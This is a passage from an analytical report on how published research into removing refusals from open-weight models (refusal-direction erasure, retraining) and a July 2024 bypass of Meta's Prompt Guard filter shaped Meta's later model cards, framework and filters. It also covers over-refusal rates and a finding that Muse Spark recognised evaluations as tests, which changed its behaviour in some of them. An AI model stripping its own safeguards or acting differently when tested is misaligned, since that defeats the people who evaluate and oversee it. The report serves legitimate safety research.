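Erasing directions had less uniform effects. In Llama 3 8B, erasing the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed only 14% to 39% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while erasing a direction representing all 11 kinds reversed 69.5%. Erasing the combined direction reversed 81% in Gemma 2 9B and 87% in Qwen 7B. So refusal in these models has a large shared component, as the 2024 paper implied, and smaller specialised ones. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger models.

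*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also separates refusals caused by missing knowledge from refusals on safety grounds. Adding the direction for either type made models refuse more, and the effect was strongest in the Llama models.

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025, according to *Minionese* (2026), that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. Cao and colleagues' detector showed the same pattern in fine-tuned models. These findings make it less likely that the refusal direction is simply the model's representation of harm.

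Models seem to differ in what else the direction carries. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, erased a single direction from three chat models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5 7B and from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy in judging 48 moral scenarios also fell, from 75% to 60%, while the other two models' accuracy stayed within the range produced by erasing random directions. Llama's direction therefore appears to carry some of the model's moral judgement as well as refusal.

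The intervention that produced the 47.5% was narrower than the one in the 2024 paper, and Llama 3.1 came out only a month after that paper, too soon for the finding to have shaped its training. The 47.5% therefore does not show that Meta had hardened the model.

### Models that reason before they answer

The 13 models tested in 2024 answered without first writing out any reasoning. Newer models such as gpt-oss write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so whether they refuse can be determined during the reasoning as well as in the answer.

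In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of internal activity and written reasoning on refusal, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and pushed its internal activity away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning in place, 70% when they deleted the reasoning, and 94% when they let it write new reasoning under the same push. When they gave the model that new reasoning without any push, it still complied with 48%. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on internal activity and partly on written reasoning, and either can preserve some refusals when the other is compromised. The extra protection from the original reasoning disappears if the model can rewrite it.

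The evidence on gpt-oss conflicts. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and three other reasoning models on 487 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. The unmodified gpt-oss-20b refused 93.4% of the prompts. Erasing one candidate direction lowered the refusal rate to 3.5%, and erasing another lowered it to 7.0%.

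Reblitz-Richardson tried three candidate directions on the same model and concluded that none removed refusal. The first reversed 4% of refusals and the second reversed none. The third stopped 88%, but only by making the model's output incoherent, so those answers did not count.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study treated broken answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a prompt as refused when its answers averaged below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, so a prompt could count as not refused even if some attempts failed. With the second direction erased, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish about 40% of its answers on the prompts that all four models had originally refused, sometimes because it fell into endless loops. The answers it finished complied almost fully. On those same prompts, its average score was 0.52 with the first direction erased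 and 0.56 with the second, counting unfinished answers as zero. A determined user could try again, so a 40% failure rate offers little protection. The two studies also used different prompts, and nobody has run both scoring methods on the same answers.

They do agree that erasing a direction damages gpt-oss-20b more than it damaged the models of 2024. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the four altered reasoning models typically scored 5% to 30% lower than the originals on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests.

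OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reason about its safety policies before answering. Consistent with this, the model's decision to refuse formed gradually during its reasoning, whereas in DeepSeek's version of Llama it was often made in the first sentence. This training may have made refusal harder to remove cleanly. But gpt-oss is also larger than the other three models and built differently, so the comparison can't show whether the training was the cause.

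### Why the finding needed open weights

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers read the activity inside the model and changed it while the model was running. Both steps required more access than a closed service gives its customers. Arditi and colleagues say their method obviously requires access to the weights. Reasoning models present a further obstacle because, as Yang, Meier and colleagues point out, closed services do not show the models' reasoning in unaltered form.

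Staff at a closed developer could run the same experiment on their own model, but they could not easily have compared 13 models from competing companies, and outsiders could not have checked the result. The work began in a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, and its lead author had no institutional affiliation. One of the seven authors worked at Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed. People with no connection to Meta, including a competitor's employee, found something important about Meta's models, which is close to what advocates of open release describe.

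The finding gave attackers a way to remove refusals without further training, which others have since built into automated tools, and gave defenders a specific weakness to work on. Fine-tuning experiments had already shown that refusals were fragile, but not where in the model the weakness lay. Developers can now train a model to keep refusing when the direction is missing, as several experimental defences do.

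Defenders can also measure the refusal direction to study why a model fails to refuse. The 2024 paper did this for a different attack, in which an apparently meaningless string of characters at the end of a request makes a model comply. In Qwen 1.8B, such a string sharply weakened the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. That test covered one model and one string, but it suggests that attacks on the prompt and attacks on the weights can both work by suppressing this direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measured the direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to study how the format of a question affects refusal. As its title indicates, a model is less likely to refuse when it has to reply with the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Evaluators who don't account for this could mistake an effect of the format for weak safety training.

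### Whether developers took it up

Llama 3 appeared two months before the paper, so its model card could not have mentioned it. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 came out within weeks of the paper, too soon for a real response. Developers first had enough time to respond in releases from late 2024 onwards, including Llama 3.3, Llama 4, gpt-oss and Mistral's later models.

A model card that included the model's refusal rate after the refusal direction was removed would count as a matched change, or as a stated response if it also credited the research.

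OpenAI came closest to discussing the refusal direction in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which accompanied gpt-oss. The paper describes removing the model's refusals by further training to see what it could do without them. Its account of that step cites earlier fine-tuning research and does not mention the refusal direction. This hardly matters for estimating the worst case, since a model that has lost its refusals is equally dangerous however it lost them. But the test did not show OpenAI whether this particular weakness was still there. Judged on that account alone, OpenAI's testing only coincided in time with the work on the refusal direction, though there may be a stronger case that it was a response to the fine-tuning papers.

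Tests on the weights give a little more evidence, mostly about Mistral. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five newer open-weight models with their predecessors after direction-based removal of refusals, nicknamed abliteration. The share of refusals that survived was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher in the newer models. Only the increase for the OLMo models clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Mistral Small 3.2 showed no clear improvement over the September 2024 version, so the weights of that pair show no visible response to the outside findings.

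The removal experiments on Meta's models stop at Llama 3.1, so they cannot show whether Llama 4 or the Muse models resist the removal of refusal any better. Tests on weights also cannot show what a developer wrote. It is unresolved whether any Llama, Mistral or OpenAI model card mentions the refusal direction, and the grade for the documents remains open.

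## What Meta's reports say, from Llama 2 to Muse Glimmer

Outsiders complained that anyone with the weights could cheaply remove Llama 2's refusals, and that the model refused too many harmless questions. Meta's safety documents from 2023 to 2026 show that it responded quickly to the complaint about excessive refusals and documented that response well, but responded late and only in part to the complaint about removing refusals.

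### Llama 2 and harmless questions

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta published with the model, described its safety testing at length. Human raters graded the chat models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts on illegal acts, hateful or harmful behaviour, and advice that calls for a qualified professional. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that the paper did not discuss what would happen if someone retrained the model.

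It did discuss false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Meta trained versions of the model on increasing amounts of safety data and found that more data made them more cautious. False refusals stayed rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on borderline prompts, which are harmless and sound alarming. One version refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

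Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) turned prompts of this kind into a public test, *XSTest*. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). With Meta's default instructions, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 38% outright and another 22% in part. Without those instructions, it refused 14% outright and 16% in part, so the default instructions caused many of these refusals.

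In August 2023, within days of the first version of XSTest, Meta published a note alongside the Llama code recommending that developers drop the default instructions. Meta said it was responding to community feedback about false refusals, but it cited no study, and ordinary users were also complaining about them. Meta could act this quickly because the change did not require changing the weights. Dropping the instructions also removed little protection against deliberate misuse, since anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

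### False refusals in Llama 3 and later

When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that better training after the main run had substantially reduced false refusals. In the model card, it added that it had heard developers' feedback, built internal tests for the problem, and made Llama 3 significantly less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless prompts. Meta gave no figure for the reduction in either document.

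The longer paper that followed in July, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported the rate of false refusals alongside the rate of violations, which are answers that break Meta's safety rules. Both rates are needed because a model could avoid every violation by refusing everything. But Meta used its own unpublished prompts, so nobody outside the company could rerun the test.

Cui and colleagues (2024) independently tested both generations in *OR-Bench*, a larger set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Llama 3 refused far fewer of them than Llama 2, but it also answered more of the toxic prompts included for comparison. Part of the improvement therefore came from refusing less in general, rather than from better distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

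The change in Llama 3's weights counts as a stated response to outside complaints. For XSTest, the grade is only "matched change" because Meta credits developers in general in the model card. A citation of XSTest in one of Meta's longer papers would strengthen the link.

This is the clearest success for outside scrutiny in the Llama series, but it is limited evidence about the effect of open weights, because anyone typing questions into a hosted copy of Llama 2 could see the false refusals. Röttger and colleagues found false refusals in GPT-4, a closed model, in the same way. Control over Llama 2's default instructions did help, because it let outsiders trace much of the problem to those instructions, but they didn't have to look inside the model or retrain it.

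Meta kept working on false refusals. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on contested political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. By April 2026 it was using an outside test, OR-Bench. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the new model's false-refusal rate on that test as 8.0%, close to GPT-5.4's 8.3% but higher than the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about 2%.

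Meta probably responded to this complaint quickly largely out of commercial interest. A model that refuses to help with ordinary programming annoys paying customers and the developers Meta wants to attract, and Meta knew how to fix the problem. Making refusals harder to remove would benefit the public, but few customers would notice, and in 2024 no developer had a method that reliably worked.

### Weapons and hacking tests for Llama 3 and Llama 4

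For Llama 3, Meta ran experiments with people as well as testing prompts. In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with search and coding tools. A second experiment gave 62 of Meta's own staff hacking challenges with and without the model. Meta found no significant benefit from using Llama 3 in either experiment.

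These two experiments measure danger better than a refusal rate does, because they test whether the model helps someone finish a task and compare it with what people could already do. But a model that refuses some questions will help less than one that answers them all, and the paper does not report repeating either experiment with a version retrained to comply. This omission matters most for the largest Llama, because Dombrowski and colleagues later found that its refusals held back the most knowledge.

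The Llama 4 model card, from April 2025, lists three critical risks: child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Meta used expert-designed tests for the weapons risk. It also concluded that the models could not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. The card reports no measurements of a retrained version, although the first papers on removing safeguards had appeared eighteen months earlier.

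In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta said its safety training was meant to save developers work and to give researchers a way to study how robust such training is. So Meta evidently knew that people were studying this and invited outsiders to test how well its refusals held up, but it published no such test itself. Both the Llama 3 and Llama 4 documents receive the grade "no visible response" on the removal findings.

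### Muse Spark, and an attack that Meta left out

Meta launched Muse Spark through its assistant, Meta AI, in April 2026 and kept the model's weights private. The safety report for Muse Spark is far more detailed than anything Meta had published for Llama. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system). It also covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), honesty, privacy and false refusals.

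Meta tested the model without any filters, and also a "helpful-only" version that had never had safety training, which gave an upper bound on what the model could do. It also tested the complete Meta AI assistant, with its own instructions, tools and filters, in faster and slower modes. The strongest refusal figures come from the complete assistant, which refused or safely answered 98.0% of prompts in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, and 99.4% in a test about chemical agents.

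Testing a helpful-only version shows what a model can do when nothing makes it refuse, which answers part of the question raised by the removal experiments. It doesn't show how cheaply someone could remove the released model's refusals, or how much more dangerous the model would become if they also trained it on specialist material. OpenAI had studied that worst case with gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Meta said it left malicious fine-tuning out of the Muse Spark assessment because it assumed a user without access to the weights.

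For a closed model, that is a sensible assumption. The report also shows that Meta will act on outside findings when it has invited the testers. A team of outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in the assistant before launch. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined. Meta named Apollo, investigated, and reported that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta stated no such responses to the removal papers in the Llama documents, but these testers were working with Meta before release rather than studying public weights afterwards.

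Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk". It then added refusals, ways to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' activity over time, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". Much of that protection exists only on Meta's servers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also rates the next version "high risk" before safeguards.

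### The 2026 framework and retraining

Meta sets out its rules for these decisions in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), the second version of its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*. Meta first tests a model, usually before adding safeguards, and rates its risk "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A high rating means that releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and Meta may then release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Before approving a release, Meta tests whether the safeguards withstand the attacks that are realistic for the planned form of release.

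For a closed service, that means attackers who can only send prompts, and for open weights the framework adds attackers "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". When Meta is considering an open release, the framework also commits it to training a model on relevant specialist tasks to estimate the most the model could do. It also allows for tests on versions that don't refuse requests.

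This is almost exactly what Gade, Lermen and their colleagues had asked developers to do in October 2023. The framework cites no outside paper for the rule, so the grade is "matched change". The grade covers Meta's testing policy, not whether Meta has followed it.

There are other plausible causes besides the removal papers. OpenAI had published its own test of this kind eight months earlier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Several additions in Meta's second version resemble provisions of that law, including protection for whistleblowers, reports on risks from internal use, and a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The law is a better explanation than a three-year-old paper for why Meta rewrote the framework in 2026, but it explains less well why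 Meta singled out attackers who retrain the model.

The rule, if applied strictly, would be hard for a dangerous open-weight model to pass. Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, and at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. Meta gives no separate pass mark for a retrained model. Volkov's retrained Llama 3 models refused far fewer than 40% of harmful prompts on a different test, and a model that behaved similarly on BioTIER would fail. A model rated high before safeguards could then pass only if its safeguards resisted retraining much better than those of any Llama 3 model in the published experiments.

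*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the 2025 version of the framework as mostly saying that Meta would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. That version listed "Do not release" as the measure for a model rated high risk. The 2026 version replaced it with "Deploy with mitigations". It also lowered the threshold for a high rating, from a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack to one that would "substantially contribute" to it. More models should therefore count as high risk, but the rating no longer rules out release, so the test against retraining matters more.

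### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer was the first open-weight model Meta released while these rules were in force, but they did not apply to it. The framework covers "Frontier AI", roughly meaning models that are trained with at least 10^26 operations or are likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. Meta said in the model card that Glimmer fell outside this definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed Glimmer for severe risks "as a matter of prudence".

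The card covers four risk areas: harmful content, mistakes the model makes as an agent, privacy, and severe risks such as weapons. Meta trained Glimmer on examples of safe behaviour and used rewards that penalised breaking its safety policies and encouraged helping with legitimate requests. The only two scores listed under safety are for privacy and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Glimmer disclosed information inappropriately in 26.4% of cases, compared with 12.1% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 53.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. Hidden instructions succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen. Both scores concern protecting the user from other people, and the card gives no refusal rate for harmful requests before or after retraining.

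Meta rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" for severe risks in all three fields, but it directly tested only the chemical and biological field. The table compares those results with the scores Meta had published for Muse Spark. All figures are percentages, and a higher score means more capability.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
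| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Glimmer is roughly level with the two models of its size. It scores below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on all six tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". Meta also ran tests on the practical obstacles that would normally stop an attacker and reached the same rating, but the card does not include the scores from those tests.

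Meta rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" for both cyberattacks and loss of control because Muse Spark had received those ratings and Glimmer is broadly weaker. But Muse Spark's assessment left out malicious fine-tuning because its users, unlike Glimmer's, did not have the weights. Muse Spark's cyber rating was based mainly on its limited ability, but also on its refusals and Meta's monitoring of misuse. Under the framework, Meta should test a model's hacking ability after fine-tuning when it releases the weights.

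The inference may still be right, because Glimmer is fairly small and fine-tuning may never bring it near the level that worried Meta. But Meta reports no measurement of this, and people could retrain the model from the day it was released. Meta offered the full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research", and according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), light fine-tuning needs only one data-centre GPU.

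In the Muse Glimmer model card, Meta advises developers to do their own safety testing but does not mention that further training can undo Meta's safety training. Qi and colleagues had reported in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Meta also reused much of the description of its safety tests almost word for word from the Llama model cards. The card's grade on the findings about removing safeguards is "no visible response".

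### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, is a harder case. It has 816 billion weights, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, and belongs to the family whose first two versions Meta had rated high risk before safeguards. The rule on attackers who retrain the model should therefore apply to it.

Meta announced that the model met the framework's thresholds for release, put the detailed results in its model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. It did not explain in the announcement how the model met them. Meta might have found that this version was less dangerous before safeguards than earlier ones, perhaps because of a change in training. Or it might have found that the extra safety training withstood retraining, which would be remarkable after the experiments on Llama. It might also have interpreted its own rule loosely, since it wrote in the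 framework only that it "would additionally consider" such attackers.

The model card and the full report should show which it was. In April 2026 Meta said its new safety reports would describe where its evaluations fell short and how it had closed the gaps. A published result for a retrained Muse Spark Open would show that Meta had put the framework's matched change, so far only a policy, into practice.

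The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Main risks tested | Versions tested | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper, 2023 | Illegal acts, hate, unqualified advice, some weapons tests | Chat models | Not discussed |
| Llama 3 paper, 2024 | Rule-breaking answers, false refusals, weapons, hacking | Model with and without filters or tools | Not reported |
| Llama 4 card, 2025 | Weapons, child safety, hacking | Model, and model with filters | Not reported |
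| Muse Spark report, 2026 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, jailbreaks, behaviour | Model, helpful-only version, complete assistant | Excluded, because the weights were closed |
| Muse Glimmer card, 2026 | Content, agents, privacy, chemical and biological weapons | Model, and model with filters | Not reported |
| Muse Spark Open announcement, 2026 | "The most severe risks" | Not stated | Not reported |

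### Safety as a property of the whole system

Meta argues that the refusals in the weights should matter less than its critics think, because a language model is one component of a product. A detailed answer about toxic chemicals may be right for a pharmaceutical company and wrong for a school, and only the company building the product knows which case applies. In the Glimmer card, as in earlier Llama cards, Meta therefore recommends that developers use the model as part of a larger system, with whatever extra safeguards the setting requires. On this view, refusal training is a reasonable default that developers should be able to change if they need to.

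The argument is strong because most people who build products with these models want them to be safe. They can add filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, ask a person to confirm risky actions, and update these safeguards without retraining the model. For example, Meta fixed jailbreaks before launching Muse Spark by changing the assistant. If a careful company accidentally weakens a model's refusals through fine-tuning, a filter can also catch some of the resulting bad answers.

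However, the extra layers also made the assistant refuse more harmless questions, which was the complaint about Llama 2. Muse Spark on its own wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions. Inside the complete assistant, the rate rose to 17.6% in the slower mode and 30.3% in the faster one.

The removal experiments concern someone who wants harmful answers and runs the model on their own machine. That person assembles the system, so advice to add safeguards has no effect on them. Meta also cannot apply the measures it relied on to lower Muse Spark's rating, such as watching for persistent misuse, to a downloaded copy. The system argument therefore addresses the concern about careless or unlucky developers, but not deliberate misuse.

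### Judging a release by what it adds

Meta's better answer to deliberate misuse is that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do. If a model provides little that an attacker couldn't get from a search engine or another free model, removing its refusals helps the attacker little. This argument doesn't depend on refusals surviving, so it could be correct even if every experiment that removed them is also correct.

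It does require a good measurement of what the model can do without refusals, including after specialist training. Ordinary knowledge tests partly provide this, since their scores hardly depend on whether a model still refuses. Glimmer's low scores in virology and molecular biology are therefore evidence in Meta's favour. They don't measure how much specialist training would add, which is why the framework calls for that training before an open release.

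Meta has not been consistent about what it compares its models with. Under the framework, an outcome counts as catastrophic only if people could not bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so the baseline excludes other AI models. In the Glimmer card, however, Meta reasons partly from the fact that larger open-weight models are more capable.

If each company compares its release with models that are already public, the standard loosens every time someone publishes a more capable model. Meta judged Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, yet Kimi K3 scores higher on three of the six tests in the table above. A company could therefore release a model as capable as Muse Spark on the grounds that it adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers in this field, without having shown that the new model or Kimi K3 is safe.

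Meta did not treat a comparable open model as a reason to lower the risk rating of Muse Spark itself, whose weights were closed. It rated Muse Spark high risk even though an unnamed open-source model scored higher on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0) in Meta's tests of practical obstacles to an attack. The two models tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats (66.7 to 53.3).

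## Version histories of the companion safety filters

Meta, OpenAI and Mistral have published companion filters for open-weight models. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and a developer can retrain or replace it without changing that model. If outside findings influence developers, the effect should be easy to see in the filters' version histories. The clearest case is Prompt Guard, a Meta filter in which a security company found a serious flaw in July 2024.

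### What a filter reads and outputs

Meta's first filter, Llama Guard, is a small Llama 2 model trained to judge conversations instead of taking part in them (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It takes as input the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer, and a numbered list of harm categories that describes what each one forbids and allows. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the numbers of the categories violated. A company can rewrite the list to suit its product without retraining the filter.

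An application can run the filter twice, once on the request before the main model receives it and once on the answer before the user sees it. The score is the probability that the filter assigns to the word "unsafe". The company running the filter chooses a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

Suppose a company uses a filter to screen 10,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches 90 attacks and also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false alarms to 99, but the filter then catches only 60 attacks. Its recall, the share of attacks it catches, falls from 90% to 60%, and its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. Most of the messages it flags are still harmless (99 out of 159) because harmless messages far outnumber attacks.

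Only the filter's threshold changed in this example. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and a new version is clearly better only if it improves one without worsening the other.

### Llama Guard from version 1 to version 4

| Version | Date | Base model | Harm categories | Languages | Reads images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | English | No |
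| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | English | No |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 8 | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 14 | 8 | Yes |

The first Llama Guard came out two months after the first four papers on removing Llama 2's refusals. But Inan and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they built it because existing tools for moderating websites did not suit chatbots. Those tools did not distinguish a user's words from an AI model's, each enforced a fixed policy, and companies could use them only as online services. The grade is "coincidence in time".

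The training data was small and uneven. Meta's own testers labelled 13,997 prompts and answers, and the team used three quarters of them for training. The full set included 3,915 prompts about planning crimes but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

Later versions mostly followed changes in the main Llama models. Meta's model card *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists the same eight languages that Llama 3.1 supports and describes new training data for tool use, another Llama 3.1 feature. Meta then released a smaller version for mobile devices. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4*, this version was meant to lower the cost of running a filter, and its harm categories follow a standard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The list is a form of outside influence rather than a finding about a flaw.

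Llama Guard 4 accepts images because Llama 4 does. The *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* describes it as a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout, one of the Llama 4 models. According to Hugging Face, Meta removed most of Scout's specialised parts, kept the part that processes every word, and trained the result partly on data it had used for Llama Guard 3.

One change in Llama Guard 3 matches an outside complaint more closely. Meta added training data to reduce false alarms while users and researchers were complaining about false refusals. But those complaints were about Llama 2-Chat, and any filter maker has to deal with false alarms. All four versions therefore get the grade "coincidence in time".

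Meta compared Llama Guard 4 with the Llama Guard 3 models on its own unpublished test of AI models' answers. Changes are in percentage points.

| Material | Harmful answers caught | Change | False alarms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | +4 | 11% | −3 |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | −2 | 3% | −1 |
| One image | 41% | +10 | 9% | 0 |
| Several images | 61% | +20 | 9% | −1 |

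The filter improved on English and on images, but it still missed about three in ten harmful answers in English and more than half in the other languages.

An outside comparison is less favourable. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) ran 35 filters on 19 groups of tests and gave each an overall score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.663 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.631. The researchers make a competing filter, which came third, and several of their tests are in Russian, which Llama Guard does not officially support. But Llama Guard 4 also did worse on the English prompts of Aegis 2.0, a public test from the chipmaker Nvidia, scoring 0.71 against its predecessor's 0.76.

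In one of the Russian tests, which used requests with deliberately disguised spelling, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 38% of the harmful requests and Llama Guard 4 missed 16%. But false alarms rose from 8% to 24%, so some of the apparent progress came from flagging more requests in general, including harmless ones.

### Prompt Guard and the July 2024 report

Meta released Prompt Guard with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Llama Guard classifies content as harmful or safe, whereas Prompt Guard is designed to detect text meant to take control of the model. Such text may be a jailbreak typed by the user or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material given to the model, such as a web page or an email. Prompt Guard is based on a small Microsoft text model and has about a hundredth of Llama Guard's parameters, so it is small enough for an application to run on all of the model's input.

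Less than a week after Prompt Guard's release, the security company Robust Intelligence published a way to bypass it. *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) describes how the company's researchers compared the filter's weights with those of the original Microsoft model and found that Meta's training had barely changed how the filter handled some ordinary text. They exploited this with a trivial alteration that left prompts readable to chatbots. The filter flagged all 450 test prompts before the alteration and only one afterwards.

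The perfect starting score probably overstated how well the filter could recognize attacks. The prompts came from a collection of harmful requests, and according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, 433 of the 450 counted as injections. Many such requests are harmful without trying to override anyone's instructions, so the first Prompt Guard evidently flagged text readily. Meta's later figures support this, since the first version caught only 21.2% of jailbreaks when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. The fall to one detection out of 450 is still a failure, because the content of the prompts had not changed.

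This discovery fits the many-eyes argument. The researchers found the flaw by comparing two sets of public weights, which nobody outside the company could have done with a closed filter. They told Meta, suggested countermeasures and filed a public report on Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. By their account, Meta acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry on the flaw, *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), lists it as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

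### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, nine months after the report. On the page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta says that it designed the filter to support Llama 4 and that developers should switch from the first version.

In the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Meta lists four main changes:

- more training data and a new training objective that reduces false alarms
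- a second, smaller filter that needs about a quarter of the computing power
- a new way of splitting text into pieces before the filter reads it, meant to resist deliberate manipulation of that step
- two labels, "benign" and "malicious", in place of separate labels for injections and jailbreaks

The change to how the filter splits text directly addresses the reported flaw, and Meta's description of the attacks it guards against covers the kind that Robust Intelligence used. Meta does not name the company in the card, and its online documentation, *PromptGuard 2*, mentions "a tokenization fix" (tokenization is the technical name for this splitting) without crediting anyone. Cisco later bought Robust Intelligence, and its undated copy of the original report, *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier*, says that Meta "fixed it", where the original said that Meta was working on a fix.

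The grade is a strong "matched change". It falls short of "stated response" because the evidence that Meta connected the repair with the report comes from the finders. A public reply from Meta on GitHub would raise the grade, as would a credit in the paper that introduced LlamaFirewall, a free package that combines Prompt Guard 2 with other checks, including one for security flaws in AI-written code.

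The outside report may not have been the only cause of the fix. Meta trained the new filter partly on data from its own attacks on earlier versions, so its staff may have found the same weakness. Meta also had a direct interest in fixing it, since it uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, according to the LlamaFirewall paper by Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues. Both factors probably helped, but neither makes it likely that Meta would have ignored a public report of a near-total failure that it had acknowledged.

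The repair was also much easier for Meta than addressing the findings about removing refusals, for which no reliable remedy existed. Robust Intelligence described one specific fault and proposed remedies, and Meta could fix the fault without retraining Llama.

Meta reports that, at 1% false alarms, recall on English jailbreaks rose from 21.2% to 97.5% with Prompt Guard 2, or to 88.7% with the smaller filter. In AgentDojo, a public test in which AI agents carry out tasks while reading untrusted material, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%, while the agents lost 3% of their usefulness. These figures do not show whether the repair worked, because Meta credits the jump in recall to the new training objective and the card gives no score for altered text.

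### Outside tests after the report

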